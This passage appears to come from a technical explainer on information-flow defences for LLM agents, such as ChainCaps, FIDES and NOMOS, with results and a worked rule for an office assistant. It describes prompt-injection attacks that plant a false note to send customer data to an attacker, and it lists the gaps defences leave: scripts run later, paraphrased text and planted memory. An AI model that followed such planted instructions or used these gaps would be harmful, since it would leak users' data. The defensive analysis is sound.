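Pass(t) is the largest set of permissions that the tool's description allows for its output. A result can therefore go only where all its inputs could go. Before a tool sends or writes anything, ChainCaps checks that the destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call. Because intersections can't add a destination, Jiang and colleagues proved that no chain of tools gives data a permission that one of its sources lacked. The exception is a signed, single-use approval for a particular request.

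In the calendar example, the appointment's budget might allow the agent only to show it to the user, while the meeting's budget also allows emails to Bob. A message based on both events could go only to the user. The context also has a budget, which shrinks with everything the model reads. Once the model had read both events, ChainCaps would block even a harmless email to Bob that gave only the meeting's new time.

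Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved indirect injection or data movements that ChainCaps couldn't fully observe, such as those through a script the agent wrote to run later.

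Results depended far more on the quality of the tool descriptions, which state where data may go:

| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The proof holds in all three rows, but it guarantees only that the agent obeys the descriptions.

ChainCaps also blocked more of the recorded attacks than a simplified version of FIDES that gave each value a single label. This is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the labels that Costa and colleagues describe can also list who may read the data, and those lists shrink in the same way when data mixes.

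### A rule for the office assistant

The firm could stop the session-two email with one rule:

```
Before send_email(to, text):
    if text has the label "customer data, supplier S"
    and the register has no entry from the past 90 days
        confirming that `to` belongs to S:
            block the email and alert an employee
```

The register lists the addresses that employees have confirmed with suppliers in the way the STPA requirement specifies. In session two, the text of the email has the customer-data label, but the attacker's address is not in the register, so the program blocks the email.

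The rule restricts where customer data can go, so it works even if the false note has lost every trace of its origin. It does, however, depend on several other conditions:

| Part | What must be true | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The customer-file reader labels everything it returns, and the label stays on whatever the model writes from it | A paraphrased summary passes as ordinary text |
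| Memory | Notes that contain customer data keep their label | The assistant saves the summary in one session and emails it in the next without a check |
| Memory | The assistant can't edit the register, and a note that says "confirmed" doesn't count | A planted document gets the attacker's address approved |
| Email tool | The program checks every final recipient, including copies and autocompleted addresses | The tool sends the summary to an unchecked address |
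| Other tools | No other tool can send data out | The assistant sends the summary another way |

Like the FIDES check, the rule would also block a harmless email. If the supplier really had changed its address, the assistant couldn't send the summary until an employee had confirmed the change. The NOMOS rules also blocked harmless actions in a simulated bank. One allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but also a legitimate payment to an account whose number appeared only in the bill. Yu and colleagues found that the agent completed 71% of harmless banking tasks with the rules and 79% without them.

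A second harmless task would fail even if every address were up to date. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send ten suppliers their summaries in one session. The first email goes through, but by the second, the context contains customer data for two suppliers, so the text gets both suppliers' labels, and no address belongs to both suppliers. The assistant could avoid this by starting a fresh session for each supplier.

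Blocking a summary can also delay deliveries, the other loss in the STPA analysis, so the alert has to reach an employee early enough for them to phone the supplier before the summary is due.
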